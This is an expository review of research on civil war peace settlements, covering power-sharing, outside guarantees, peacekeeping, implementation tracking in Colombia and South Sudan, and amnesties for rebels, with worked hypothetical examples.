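*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie 2003) gives the best-known estimate of how long settlements last. It covers the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and counts how many of the four dimensions of power-sharing each agreement included. Its survival analysis, which compares how long each peace lasted, found that peace was more likely to last when an agreement included more dimensions.

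They explain this by former enemies' fear of each other. A group with officers in the army is harder to attack, and a group with its own regional government is harder to deprive of money. If one of these protections fails, the group still has the others.

However, because the model counts dimensions, it estimates the same hazard ratio for each one added, which can hide large differences between them. The table below shows an invented example in which military and territorial sharing each halve the hazard, political and economic sharing have no effect, and every combination of dimensions is equally common.

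| Dimensions in the agreement | Average hazard, relative to no power-sharing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.25 |

Each added dimension of power-sharing lowers the hazard of a settlement failing by 25% to 33% on average, although half of the dimensions have no effect. A negotiator who looked only at the number of dimensions might therefore offer cabinet seats and a share of the oil money without making the settlement more likely to last.

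The number of cases is also small. Over 30 of the 38 settlements included some power-sharing, which leaves few without any for comparison. If the 38 were divided into two groups of 19 by how much power-sharing they had, and 10 settlements failed in the group with less and 5 in the group with more, power-sharing would appear to halve the risk. But a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time by chance alone. Survival analysis draws more information from the same cases because it uses the date of each failure, but it also has to account for other influences on peace, such as national wealth and the severity of the war.

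There is even less evidence on single dimensions. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, had only 16 agreements with military terms to study, from 1980 to 1996. The four dimensions may also leave out something important. Fontana (2020) repeated the analysis in Hartzell and Hoddie's 2007 book, *Crafting Peace*, and found that the creation of commissions, which earlier work had overlooked, mattered in the long term.

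### Whether costly terms help

In *From Words to Deeds*, Jarstad and Nilsson (2008) studied peace agreements reached after the Cold War and recorded which terms the parties carried out. They report that peace was more likely to last when the parties carried out military and territorial terms. They think this is because a government gives up more by accepting these terms than by accepting political ones, so its acceptance is stronger evidence that it is serious about peace.

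DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen (2009), in *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements*, argued that agreements are less likely to last when they require large concessions from the government, because it has more reason to abandon them. Rebels may foresee this and attack first, or they may lose patience while the government delays. In their data, from 1989 to 2005, agreements lasted longer if they included military integration or autonomy. Political power-sharing had a negative but statistically insignificant effect on duration.

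Two studies agree about which terms go with a longer peace but disagree about why. Jarstad and Nilsson call military and territorial terms costly, while DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen call military integration and autonomy the less costly concessions. Each team's result fits its theory because of how the team labelled the terms. To decide between the theories, researchers would have to measure how costly each concession was to the government.

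Both theories could also be partly right. Suppose a sincere government values peace at 10 units a year and an insincere one values it at 2. Both would accept a concession that lost them 1 unit a year, so the rebels couldn't use it to tell them apart. Only the sincere government would accept a loss of 5. But if the loss later rose to 12, even the sincere government would want to break the agreement. In this example, the loss should be large enough to deter an insincere government, but not so large that a sincere one would abandon the agreement.

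Sierra Leone suggests another reason why political terms might do less than territorial or military ones to make a settlement last. *The Implementation of the Lomé Agreement in Sierra Leone* describes how the rebels entered the cabinet as a minority while the existing government stayed in power. The movement then split, and because its leaders were living in the capital, the government could easily arrest Sankoh and remove the rebel threat. A government can outvote, dismiss or arrest a minister within a day, but a group with its own regional administration or officers in the army may keep some independent strength. In Powell's model, that strength gives the government a reason to keep its promises.

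Differences in samples and measures also help explain why these two studies found less benefit from political terms than Hartzell and Hoddie's count implies. Hartzell and Hoddie examined 38 wars over more than fifty years, most of them during the Cold War. Jarstad and Nilsson examined 83 agreements over only sixteen years, and a single war can produce several agreements. DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen count an agreement as over if a new one replaces it, even when the new agreement is better and fighting has not resumed. That rule could make temporary coalition governments look worse than they are.

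Jarstad and Nilsson's measure also depends on what the parties did after signing. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019) report in *Power-sharing* that the parties carried out about 75% of the political pacts, 55% of the territorial ones and 34.5% of the military ones. Merging two armies takes time, so a settlement that collapses within weeks can't have a merged army. Military terms may therefore be linked to lasting peace partly because peace gave the parties time to carry them out.

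### Shares of office and limits on rulers

Most terms in a settlement benefit leaders. *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) examines whether rules that protect everyone do more to prevent war. It compares three kinds of rule around the world. Inclusive rules give groups a share of central government, dispersive rules give powers to regions, and constraining rules, such as civil liberties and independent courts, limit what any ruler can do. Only constraining rules reduced the risk of civil war.

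Gates and colleagues explain this by who benefits. A cabinet seat protects the politician who holds it, but an independent court can also protect a farmer whom soldiers would otherwise rob or arrest. People who feel safe have less reason to join a rebellion, so rebel leaders find it harder to recruit. This fits Besley and Persson's model, in which the risk of violence falls when rules limit how much the winner can take.

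Yet the finding is weaker evidence about peace settlements than it first appears. Bormann and colleagues report that Gates and his co-authors found a benefit from inclusive rules in societies that had recently had a civil conflict, as every country with a new peace settlement has. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) add, in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, that inclusive rules are common after conflicts, while constraining rules are comparatively rare there and much more closely associated with electoral democracy. Comparing constraining rules with other kinds may therefore partly mean comparing settled democracies with countries just out of a war.

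The data also include some rules that are not followed in practice. They list Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as one of the best examples of inclusive power-sharing because its 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots a large share of the government. But Sambanis points out that the island has been partitioned since the Turkish invasion of 1974, and that the internationally recognised government does not represent the Turkish Cypriot north.

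Sharing office might also lead to limits on rulers later. Hartzell and Hoddie studied post-war states from 1948 to 2006 and found that power-sharing was associated with more independent judges. They argue that judges can rule against a government more safely when no single group controls the army, the budget and the ministries. If so, a country might need to share office before its courts can restrain its rulers, and a study that treats the two as alternatives would understate the value of sharing office.

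### Written rules and actual inclusion

The Cyprus example raises the question of whether written rules matter if they don't change who governs. Switzerland has long had a grand coalition that its constitution doesn't require, and since 1999 Nigerian politicians have alternated the presidency between northerners and southerners. By contrast, the signatories of Angola's 1991 peace agreement did not share power under it.

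Bormann and colleagues tested this by combining data on written rules with the Ethnic Power Relations data on who holds power. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In a simple linear model, let *a* be the effect of the rules on inclusion, and *b* the effect of inclusion on conflict when the rules stay the same. The part that passes through inclusion is *a* × *b*, and the rest of the total effect is direct. If *a* were 0.4, *b* were −0.2 and the total effect were −0.07, inclusion would account for −0.08 and the direct effect would be +0.01.

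Countries with inclusive written rules brought more ethnic groups into government, but this had no clear effect on the overall risk of ethnic war. When Bormann and colleagues separated two types of war, they found that more inclusion went with fewer rebellions by excluded groups but more fighting between groups that shared power. They found little evidence that the written rules directly affected either type.

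The estimated changes were small. Moving from no inclusive rules to the maximum raised the yearly chance of fighting between coalition partners by 0.023 percentage points, or about one extra conflict in 4,300 country-years. It lowered the yearly chance of a rebellion by an excluded group by 0.017 points, or about one fewer conflict in 5,900 country-years. The data include only 15 conflicts between partners and 35 with excluded groups, so coding a few cases differently could change the balance between the two effects.

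Rules that gave powers to regions reduced the risk of ethnic conflict by increasing the share of people whose ethnic group had autonomy. The effect on conflicts over territory was not quite statistically significant.

Bormann and colleagues also tested the reverse possibility, that actual inclusion works by producing written rules. It didn't seem to, since almost all of its effect was direct. Their method assumes that they have controlled for everything that influences both inclusion and conflict, but a government's private fears of revolt would be hard to control for. Most of their evidence also concerns conflict in general. When they separated countries that had a previous war from those that hadn't, the effects had the same direction in both groups but were weaker where there had been no war.

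### Whether power-sharing hardens divisions

Donald Rothchild and Philip Roeder argued in 2005 that power-sharing between ethnic groups can be an obstacle to peace. Wucherpfennig summarises their objection as being that power-sharing deepens divisions, weakens ties that cut across them and makes crises between groups more likely to escalate. If a constitution reserves posts for each group, politicians compete mainly for the votes of their own group, and they can win by accusing rivals of conceding too much to other groups. If each group also has a veto, a dispute over taxes can stop the government from working.

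Lebanon is the usual example of power-sharing that failed. Maronite Christians, Sunnis and Shia shared power, but civil war broke out in 1975. Defenders of power-sharing can cite Belgium, where language communities share power and there has been no armed conflict since 1945. Belgium is missing from studies limited to countries coming out of a war, which may make power-sharing look more dangerous than it is. But Belgium is also rich and stable, so its peace may have little to do with power-sharing.

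Rothchild and Roeder prefer to divide power between separate institutions and to keep some disputes out of government altogether by protecting civil liberties. Their approach resembles the constraining rules that Gates and colleagues favour. Both are hard to put into practice because a country that has just had a civil war rarely has courts strong enough to enforce such limits.

### Whether rewards create new rebels

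Denis Tull and Andreas Mehler raised a different objection in 2005, that letting rebels win ministries by fighting may lead other ambitious people to take up arms for the same reward. In *The Local Arena of Power Sharing*, they count 19 peace accords in Africa between 1999 and 2008, 18 of which promised rebels some share of power. Mehler (2009), in *Peace and Power Sharing in Africa*, notes that these accords usually involve top politicians and military leaders, who may also be the ones who benefit.

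The 18-in-19 chance of a share of power applies only to rebels who reached an accord, and leaves out those whom the government killed, imprisoned or drove into exile first. If a new rebel leader had a one-in-ten chance of reaching an accord, the chance of winning a share of power would be about 9%.

Ottmann found less violence from groups outside the settlement in countries that gave rebels more ministries, which is some evidence that such deals don't encourage others to fight. But he looked only at the country that made the deal, for up to five years, so his results can't show whether people in neighbouring countries learned that rebellion is rewarded.

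### Armed groups outside the deal

A settlement can hold between its signatories while other groups keep fighting. Sudan's 2005 agreement ended the government's long war with the southern rebels. That year, the government escalated its campaign in Darfur, and fighting also grew in South Kordofan and Blue Nile between government forces and the southern rebels' former allies. In Burundi, a power-sharing government took office in 2005, but PRIO's *Power-sharing and Peacebuilding in Burundi* describes repeated delays in carrying out a ceasefire with the last rebel group, which did not sign one until 2006.

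In the settlements Ottmann studied, deaths in fighting between signatories fell from over 1,200 a month at first to roughly 200 a month five years later. Deaths in fighting with groups outside the deal fell less, from about 800 a month to 500. These figures appear to be totals across all the settlements, because fighting with outside groups killed an average of 13 people a month per settlement. The fall in deaths between signatories may be partly due to failed settlements dropping out of the data.

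Ottmann compared two kinds of power-sharing that former enemies had put into practice. The personal kind gives rebel leaders ministries, and the structural kind consists of regional autonomy, reserved seats in parliament or proportional elections. He argues that ministers can use public money to reward their followers and pay soldiers to suppress everyone else, while autonomy and new electoral rules spread that money more widely and give outsiders more room to organise.

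His estimates fit this argument. The model predicts 27 deaths a month from fighting with outside groups when there are no rebel ministers, 19 when there are two, and 10 when there are six. Structural arrangements are associated with more violence. Predicted deaths rise from 13 a month with no arrangements to 30 with one, 76 with two, and 207 with three. The predictions for two and three are very uncertain because only 127 of the 2,319 months in the data had more than one arrangement.

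The pattern also appeared when Ottmann compared each settlement with itself over time. But this comparison can't rule out that rebels were more willing to join a government when outside groups were already losing.

If Ottmann is right about the mechanism, some of the peace that follows power-sharing comes from repression. The government accommodates one armed group, and the two then use force against the other groups. A study of the signatories alone would attribute all of the peace to accommodation. Such a peace may also depend on a continuing supply of money. In South Sudan, rebel leaders contained ethnic tensions within their own ranks by handing out resources while they shared power with Khartoum, but civil war broke out a few years after independence.

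Ottmann's results also complicate the case for autonomy. DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen found that agreements with autonomy lasted longer, but Ottmann found more violence from outsiders under structural power-sharing. Both can be true of the same settlement, since a regional government may satisfy the group that runs it and anger that group's local rivals.

### Settlement compared with victory

In *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), Monica Toft compared civil wars that ended between 1940 and 2002 and found that those ended by negotiated settlement were more likely to restart than those one side won. Rebel victories produced the most stable peace. She argues that a lasting peace requires a government that can punish people who return to war as well as reward those who don't. Settlements usually provide the rewards but leave the government too weak to punish. Victorious rebels have an effective army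 and need to win public support.

Victories may look more stable than settlements partly because the two tend to end different kinds of wars. A side that can win has little reason to negotiate, so settlements are more common where neither side could defeat the other. Both sides may then still be strong enough to fight again. Some lists of wars also overstate how stable victory is, as the case of Somalia showed. Peace agreements have also changed since the Cold War, partly because outside powers now send peacekeepers more often.

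The definition of renewed war also matters. Toft's main example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's rebels took the capital in 1986. Other groups began fighting his government in the north that same year, and the Lord's Resistance Army, which emerged soon after, fought there for about two decades. Museveni's victory looks stable only if a war with new opponents doesn't count as a failure. Counting renewed wars also leaves out what the winners do to the people they defeated.

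Even if victory leads to a more stable peace, one side has to keep fighting until it wins. In a hypothetical case, a settlement would end a war today but leave a 40% chance of another five-year war, while a victory would leave a 15% chance. The expected length of future war is two years after the settlement (40% of five) and nine months after the victory, so fighting on would reduce the total only if victory came within 15 months. This calculation assumes that the side that fights on is certain to win, which a government in a long war has little reason to believe.

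Sambanis points out that a government much stronger than the rebels may still need to share power to end a war, and that most analysts would record the result as a victory. Nigeria's long peace after the Biafran war, for example, counts in favour of victory when victories are compared with settlements, although it may have owed as much to the government's concessions to the Igbos.

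## Implementation and outside guarantees

During the Biafran war, the Nigerian government offered the Igbos an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Igbo police in their own areas. They refused to sign a ceasefire because they feared a massacre, and the war went on until the government won in 1970.

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that civil war talks fail mainly because the parties fear being attacked after they disarm. After a war between states, each army can go home and defend its own border if the enemy cheats. But a country that settles a civil war must end up with one army. At least one side must therefore give up the force that protects it while there are no neutral police or courts, which is when the commitment problem is most dangerous.

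Powell's model supports slow disarmament, but Walter doubts that a slower timetable would solve the problem. Under any timetable, one side eventually can no longer defend itself, and its enemy only has to wait until then. She also thinks groups might reject a plan that was 95% safe if the other 5% meant annihilation.

An outside power can help by promising to protect whoever disarms. In the earlier bargaining example, the rebels had a 50% chance of winning now and a 10% chance after disarming, so no deal was possible. Suppose an outside army would raise that 10% to 80% if it came to their defence. If the rebels think there is a 50% chance that it will come, their chance of winning after disarming is 45%, and they can accept a deal even if the government keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. If they think the chance that it will come is only 25%, their chance of winning is 27.5%,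 and they will settle only if they get some of those savings.

A guarantee can work without being certain, but the rebels have to believe it. Walter says this requires a guarantor with its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish either side, and some way to show its resolve, such as stationing troops where the rebels assemble to disarm.

### Settlements with and without a guarantee

Walter tested her argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years.

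| Type of war | Settlement lasted five years | One side won |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks, without a guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

The study compares six successes in six wars with an outside guarantee to two successes in 35 wars without one, but 24 of those 35 wars had no serious talks. Among wars with talks, the success rate was six out of six with a guarantee and two out of 11 without one. A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 440 times.

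A second study, *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (Walter 1997), leaves out the smallest wars and extends the period to 1992. Of its 29 wars, 17 had serious talks, 13 had a signed settlement and eight had a settlement that lasted. Its list of settlements drops two from Lebanon and adds those in El Salvador and Mozambique, where UN missions oversaw the peace. If those missions count as guarantees, all six signed settlements with a guarantee lasted, while five of the seven without one failed.

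The guarantees varied widely in strength. Syria sent about 30,000 troops to Lebanon in 1976, while Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops to Zimbabwe in 1979. In Sudan in 1972, the southern rebels had only the Ethiopian emperor's promise that they would be safe. But the Sudanese agreement gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's agreement did not address the political dispute. Walter found that agreements with weaker guarantees tended to have stronger and more detailed terms. This fits the bargaining example, in which a less believable guarantee can work if former rebels keep more of the benefits of peace.

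Walter's perfect record for guarantees warrants caution. She counts Sudan's settlement as a success, but war returned in 1983 after the government dismantled southern autonomy. She also counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement, although historians usually date the civil war there from 1975 to 1990. In Laos and Vietnam, foreign forces withdrew after a settlement and fighting resumed, but she codes both wars as having no guarantee, so these failures don't count against guarantees. Outside powers may also offer protection mainly where they expect a deal to hold.

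Only one of the seven separatist wars in Walter's data ended in a settlement, and that one, in Sudan, kept the country together. This result fits poorly with her theory, which implies that separatist wars should be easier to settle because each side could keep an army if they divided the country. Walter suggests that governments refuse partition because they fear looking weak to other challengers.

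Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) found that outside guarantees in peace agreements did not ensure a lasting peace, although power-sharing terms improved its chances. Their result may differ from Walter's partly because the two studies count different things as guarantees. *Witnesses and Guarantors*, a chapter on the law of peace agreements, points out that simply naming a state as guarantor has few legal consequences. A study that treats signing an agreement and sending troops to enforce it as the same kind of guarantee could easily miss the effect of the troops.

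### Scoring implementation

A guarantee is meant to get the two sides through the period when they carry out the deal. Hoddie and Hartzell studied 16 agreements with military terms and found that carrying out those terms in full significantly improved the prospects for peace. Like Jarstad and Nilsson, they think leaders show sincerity by taking steps that involve sacrifice and risk, since a leader who merges his troops with the enemy's gives up some of his war aims and may face a revolt by his own followers. But a leader who expects the war to restart has good reason to delay the merger, so the delay may predict the war without causing it.

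The Peace Accords Matrix, which Madhav Joshi, Jason Quinn and Patrick Regan helped to build, covers many more types of provision. *The Ties That Bind* (Nathan 2019) describes it as a dataset of 34 comprehensive accords from 1989 to 2012, with 51 types of provision, from ceasefires to judicial reform. For each of the ten years after signing, coders give each provision in an accord 0 if nobody has started it, 1 for minimal progress, 2 for intermediate progress and 3 for full implementation. The accord's score for the year is the sum of these scores as a percentage of the maximum possible.

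Suppose an accord has five provisions. The ceasefire and the release of prisoners score 3 each, disarmament scores 2, a new constitution 1 and land reform 0. The total is 9 out of 15, or 60%. Releasing prisoners has the same weight as disarming an army, so former rebels can be in much more danger under one accord than under another with the same score.

Peace may also produce a high implementation score. Suppose implementation has no effect on war, but every accord gains eight percentage points a year while peace lasts. An accord that collapses after three years ends with a score of 24%, and one that survives for ten ends with 80%. Comparing the final scores would make it look as if implementation had kept the peace.

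Yearly scores reduce this problem, because researchers can compare accords of the same age and then see which ones fail. Some of the problem remains, since a government planning an attack may stop carrying out the accord months beforehand. The scores for some provisions also measure peace directly. The ceasefire score, for example, falls by definition when fighting resumes. Vreeland similarly criticized the Polity score for incorporating political violence.

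These problems affect a comparison in *Kroc Institute identifies Colombia's next steps in fourth peace implementation report*, from the University of Notre Dame. The Kroc Institute, which runs the Matrix, found that new dissident groups were less likely to appear where implementation was robust. It also found that social reforms take longer than security programmes, so a government may collect the rebels' weapons years before it gives their supporters land.

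Outsiders can speed up implementation with money as well as troops. *International Third Parties and the Implementation of Comprehensive Peace Agreements* argues that a credible prospect of outside resources helps poor states implement accords. Outsiders could also withhold aid to punish a government that stops implementing an accord, but this would do little to protect a disarmed group from an imminent attack.

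### Peacekeepers

Peacekeepers can watch troop movements, report violations, and stand between forces that might otherwise attack out of fear, even though most missions are too small to defeat a national army. Page Fortna found in her statistical work that peace lasted longer where peacekeepers were present, and her estimates imply that they cut the risk of renewed war by more than half.

A simple comparison would miss most of this effect because peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases. Fortna found, for example, that they were less likely to go where one side had won outright. To see how much this can matter, suppose a hypothetical 100 easy cases have a 20% risk of renewed war, 100 hard cases have a 60% risk, and peacekeepers halve the risk in both.

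| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Expected new wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| With peacekeepers | 20 | 80 | 26 out of 100 |
| Without peacekeepers | 80 | 20 | 28 out of 100 |

In this example, peacekeepers halve the risk everywhere they go but look almost useless. If real missions also tend to go to the harder cases, peacekeeping looks less effective than it is. Researchers can correct only for the difficulties they measure. Peacekeepers also usually need the government's consent, and a government that consents may already want peace, which would make peacekeeping look more effective than it is.

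Earlier studies of peacekeeping had generally looked at one effect at a time, such as shorter wars or fewer recurrences. In a 2019 study, Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Nygård combined these effects in a simulation of 2001 to 2013. They estimated that if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, it would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two thirds and saved 150,000 lives compared with having no peacekeeping. That comes to about $1.3 million per life, counting no other benefit. The result depends on whether the hypothetical missions would have worked as well as the real ones.

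In 2021, Barbara Walter, Lise Howard and Fortna reviewed the statistical research and found that it consistently linked peacekeeping to less violence and longer peace. The studies use different methods, so a single modelling mistake is less likely to explain the finding. But many examine the same few dozen missions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent tests would be.

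### Colombia since 2016

Colombia's accord with the FARC, the country's largest rebel group, nearly failed before it could be implemented. CIPS's *The Promise of Peace and Justice in Colombia* reports that 50.2% of voters rejected the first version in October 2016. The two sides revised it, and Congress ratified the new version that November.

The FARC handed its weapons to UN observers in 2017 and became a political party. According to the UN Verification Mission in Colombia, more than 11,000 former fighters are still taking part in reintegration almost ten years later. The core of the settlement between the two signatories has therefore held. But some fighters never accepted it, and in 2019 the FARC's former chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, announced a return to arms.

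The rest of the accord has moved more slowly. The Kroc Institute tracks 578 commitments. The University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute releases eighth report on Colombian peace agreement implementation* reports that by November 2023, nearly halfway through a 15-year plan, the parties had completed just under a third of them and had not started about a tenth. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Advancing from Partial Peace in Colombia* cites a Kroc figure of 13% completed for the accord's chapter on the rights of ethnic communities.

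Land reform is further along. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2026) says the state had formalised ownership of 3.9 million hectares, 56% of its goal, by March 2026. At that average pace, the state would reach the goal in 2033, about two years late. Legislation has extended the accord's development programmes for the worst-affected regions to 2037.

Nobody outside Colombia can force the government to carry out the peace accord. The UN mission reports to the Security Council every 90 days, and the Kroc Institute publishes counts of the provisions carried out. Domestic law provides more pressure, because a 2017 constitutional amendment requires governments to implement the accord in good faith for three full presidential terms.

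The state was also slow to take over the areas that the FARC left. Dissidents and criminal groups competed for them, and the UN has verified the killing of hundreds of former fighters. The Rio Times' *Colombia Peace Process 2026* puts the combined strength of all armed groups at over 25,000, up about 85% since 2017, although counts of clandestine groups are rough. President Gustavo Petro's government tried to negotiate with several of these groups at once. Its ceasefires began in January 2023, before the government and the groups had agreed how to monitor compliance and before anyone had agreed to act as monitor.

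The UN mission says that acute problems persist in the areas with the largest gaps in implementation. Poor implementation may have allowed armed groups to grow, but officials also find it hard to survey land or build roads in areas those groups control.

### South Sudan since 2018

South Sudan's 2018 agreement between President Salva Kiir and the rebel leader Riek Machar had more outside backing on paper. Regional governments brokered it, and their organisation, IGAD, became one of its guarantors. An international commission monitors it. UN peacekeepers have been in the country since independence in 2011, but civil war still broke out in 2013.

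The agreement reduced the fighting, and Machar became first vice-president in a unity government in 2020. But the government never completed a new constitution or merged the rival forces into a single national army, and it has repeatedly postponed elections. Daily Maverick's *Arrest, prosecution of Riek Machar signals crisis for South Sudan's fragile peace* (2025) argues that the agreement also lacked important checks on decision-making that were in its 2015 predecessor.

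Kiir broke a central term in 2023, when he dismissed the defence minister and took the ministry from Machar's party. The monitoring commission condemned him, but Kiir's party kept the ministry. In March 2025, after a militia drawn mainly from Machar's ethnic group attacked an army base, Kiir put Machar under house arrest. Prosecutors later charged Machar with treason, murder and crimes against humanity.

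IGAD warned that South Sudan risked returning to war. Meanwhile, allAfrica's *Race Against Time to Stabilise South Sudan As Elections Loom* reports that Uganda, an IGAD member, sent troops to support Kiir's army. In Walter's terms, Uganda had the interest and the force to act, but it acted to help one side, so a disarmed opposition could hardly rely on it for protection.

By autumn 2025, British and Norwegian diplomats said the ceasefire no longer held. Sudan War Monitor's *Diplomats report "consistent breaches" of South Sudan's fragile peace* quotes them describing regular clashes between the two main parties in at least four states. The worst conflict has been in Upper Nile, Unity and Jonglei. Recent violence in Jonglei alone had displaced over 280,000 people by early 2026. By January 2026, ceasefire monitors had recorded a 43% increase in hostilities involving signatories.

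Kiir has replaced Machar's allies in government with members of a splinter faction friendly to him. In July 2026 he also removed the agreement's requirements for a census and a new constitution before elections, according to allAfrica's *Credible Elections Are No Longer Possible in South Sudan*. Voter registration for the 22 December vote had not begun by October (Diarra, *South Sudan Election 2026 Faces a Credibility Test*, 2026). The parties were due to resume talks in Juba on 9 November, according to The Rio Times' *South Sudan Election Talks Set to Resume* (2026).

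On paper, the agreement still exists and two parties still share office. A dataset that recorded only whether the former rebels' party had ministers would miss the arrest of its leader and the renewed fighting.

Colombia and South Sudan both had outside monitors, so monitoring alone can't explain why the signatories' peace has held better in Colombia. USIP's *After the Agreement* observes that almost every modern peace agreement sets up an oversight body. The Colombian state was far stronger than the FARC and faced little risk of losing the capital to it, while in South Sudan, Kiir and Machar each had forces that could threaten the other's hold on power.

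### Peace without an outside enforcer

Walter's two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, avoided the most dangerous part of a settlement, which is disarming rival armies. In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants had done most of the fighting while the national army stayed largely out of it. Yemen's royalists had no regular army and had to negotiate with tribal leaders for men before each large operation. In both countries, the parties could buy the loyalty of generals or tribes instead.

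Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives also agreed to divide political posts equally and alternate the presidency. Each party knew that it would be back in office within a few years, and that its rival could repay any mistreatment when the rival's turn came. But the deal left out everyone else. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl date the end of the war to 1966, so it counts as a lasting settlement on only some lists.

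South Africa relied more on law. Nathan describes how the white government feared revenge and the seizure of property, while the African National Congress feared a coup by parts of the apartheid army. The two sides wrote their settlement into an interim constitution in 1993, which made it supreme law and gave a new Constitutional Court the power to enforce it. In 1996 the court refused to approve the first draft of the permanent constitution because it broke some of the principles the parties had agreed on, and the elected assembly then changed the draft.

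Constitutional promises are too common to explain South Africa's success alone. Nathan links 27 of the 34 accords in the Matrix to constitutional reform. Constitutional rules also need someone to enforce them. White South Africans had protection outside the courts as well. They owned much of the economy and held many senior posts in the army and civil service, so the new government had practical reasons to keep its promises. Their main party left the unity government in 1996, but the civil war many had feared did not follow.

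## Amnesty offers to rebels

South Africa's interim constitution also promised an amnesty for politically motivated crimes. Under a 1995 law, police officers and guerrillas could avoid prosecution by telling a commission the full truth about what they had done.

An amnesty is a legal or policy measure that removes criminal liability for whole categories of crime, according to PeaceRep's *Amnesties*, which summarises research led by Queen's University Belfast. It can stop investigations and often frees people already convicted. Mallinder (2018) notes that an amnesty can be limited or broad, and conditional or unconditional. In her dataset, 22% of amnesties cover genocide, war crimes or other grave abuses.

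Dancy, Thoms and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database*, similarly find that about 24% of amnesties forgive human rights violations. Their data cover every country from 1970 to 2020 and include 554 amnesties for armed opposition groups. The data also include 205 amnesties for the state's own agents, which are not concessions to rebels.

### What an amnesty is for

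A fighter who wants to go home may stay with the rebels because the police would arrest him if he left. An amnesty removes that reason to stay, and the government can offer it without the rebel leaders' agreement. Every fighter who accepts weakens the rebels, so the offer can achieve some of what a military campaign would. *Amnesty as a weapon of war* (Loyle, Binningsbø and Gates, 2026) examines this use of amnesty.

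Governments also use amnesties to reach a deal with rebel leaders. In the earlier $100 example, war was worth $30 to the rebels, and the government would give up to $70 to avoid it. If peace would also send the rebel leaders to prison, which they would pay $50 to avoid, they need at least $80 to stop fighting, and no deal is possible. With an amnesty, they need only $30. The amnesty is worth $50 to the leaders and may take nothing from the government, though their victims lose something.

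After a war, an amnesty may help keep the fighting from restarting. A government that has agreed not to attack its former enemies can still prosecute them, as South Sudan's has prosecuted Machar. Former rebels who expect this have a reason to hide their weapons and keep in touch with their old units. An amnesty reduces the commitment problem by limiting one way a government could break the deal.

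Algeria used amnesties for more than one of these purposes. *How and When Amnesty during Conflict Affects Conflict Termination* (Daniels 2020) describes a 1999 amnesty law that formed part of negotiations with the Islamic Salvation Army, the more moderate of the two main rebel groups. About 1,500 fighters accepted the amnesty within its six-month limit. President Bouteflika then issued a second amnesty that covered all crimes. The Islamic Salvation Army's leaders and a faction of the hardline Armed Islamic Group stopped fighting, and another 2,000 to 4,000 fighters surrendered. The army had largely destroyed the rest of the Armed Islamic Group by 2002.

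But the Islamic Salvation Army had been observing a ceasefire since 1997, so the amnesties can't explain why it stopped fighting, though they may explain why it then disbanded. Another splinter group refused the offer and later joined al-Qaeda.

### How a standing offer could encourage rebellion

Algerian fighters who ignored the first deadline got better terms than those who met it. Rebels elsewhere could conclude that they should wait for a better offer, and people who have not yet rebelled could conclude that they would face little punishment if they lost.

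Suppose a group has a 10% chance of winning a rebellion. Winning would be worth 100 to the group, and losing would bring a punishment worth −15. The rebellion is worth −3.5 on average (10 − 13.5), so the group does not rebel. If it thinks a defeated rebel has a 50% chance of an amnesty, the expected punishment halves and the rebellion is worth 3.25. Rebelling becomes worthwhile once the chance of an amnesty passes about 26%.

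A government can reduce this danger by limiting the amnesty to crimes committed before a fixed date. That works only if people believe the government won't move the date, and a government fighting a long war has good reasons to move it. In a summary of his research for FriEnt, a German peacebuilding network, Geoff Dancy argues that blanket amnesties are especially harmful because future rebels learn from them that even extreme violence goes unpunished.

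### Whether amnesties end wars

Most amnesties for rebels come during the fighting. Daniels counts 269 wartime amnesties between 1975 and 2011, compared with 68 post-war ones in another dataset for the same years. Dancy's dataset goes back to 1946 and contains 297 amnesty laws, about 60% of them from wartime, according to the FriEnt summary. That would be roughly 180 wartime amnesties, far fewer than Daniels finds in a shorter period. Daniels and Dancy must be counting different things, perhaps because Daniels records amnesties separately for each pairing of a government and a rebel group.

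Dancy (2018), in *Deals with the Devil?*, found that wartime amnesties did not help to resolve civil wars. Amnesties helped only when passed after the fighting had stopped, when helping can only mean keeping the war from restarting. They were also more effective as part of a peace agreement. Amnesties that gave immunity for serious rights violations had no observable effect on peace.

Daniels found that wartime amnesties can help wind down a conflict. She distinguished four outcomes: a settlement, a government victory, a rebel victory and a reduction in fighting. She also distinguished amnesties that simply reward rebels for stopping from those that reduce the commitment problem by making a deal safer for rebels and those that give the government a military advantage. Amnesties had their strongest effect when they reduced the commitment problem, which surprised her because people usually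 think of amnesty as a reward. Amnesties could lead to settlements, but they could also help the government on the battlefield.

Both results fit the idea that an amnesty does more to protect a peace deal than to bring one about. In Dancy's data, an amnesty within a peace agreement comes with other terms, such as disarmament or seats in parliament, that give both sides something to lose. An amnesty that a government decrees on its own during a war offers rebels no such protection. But agreements that include an amnesty may also be more serious in other ways, so the amnesty's apparent effect could come from the rest of the deal.

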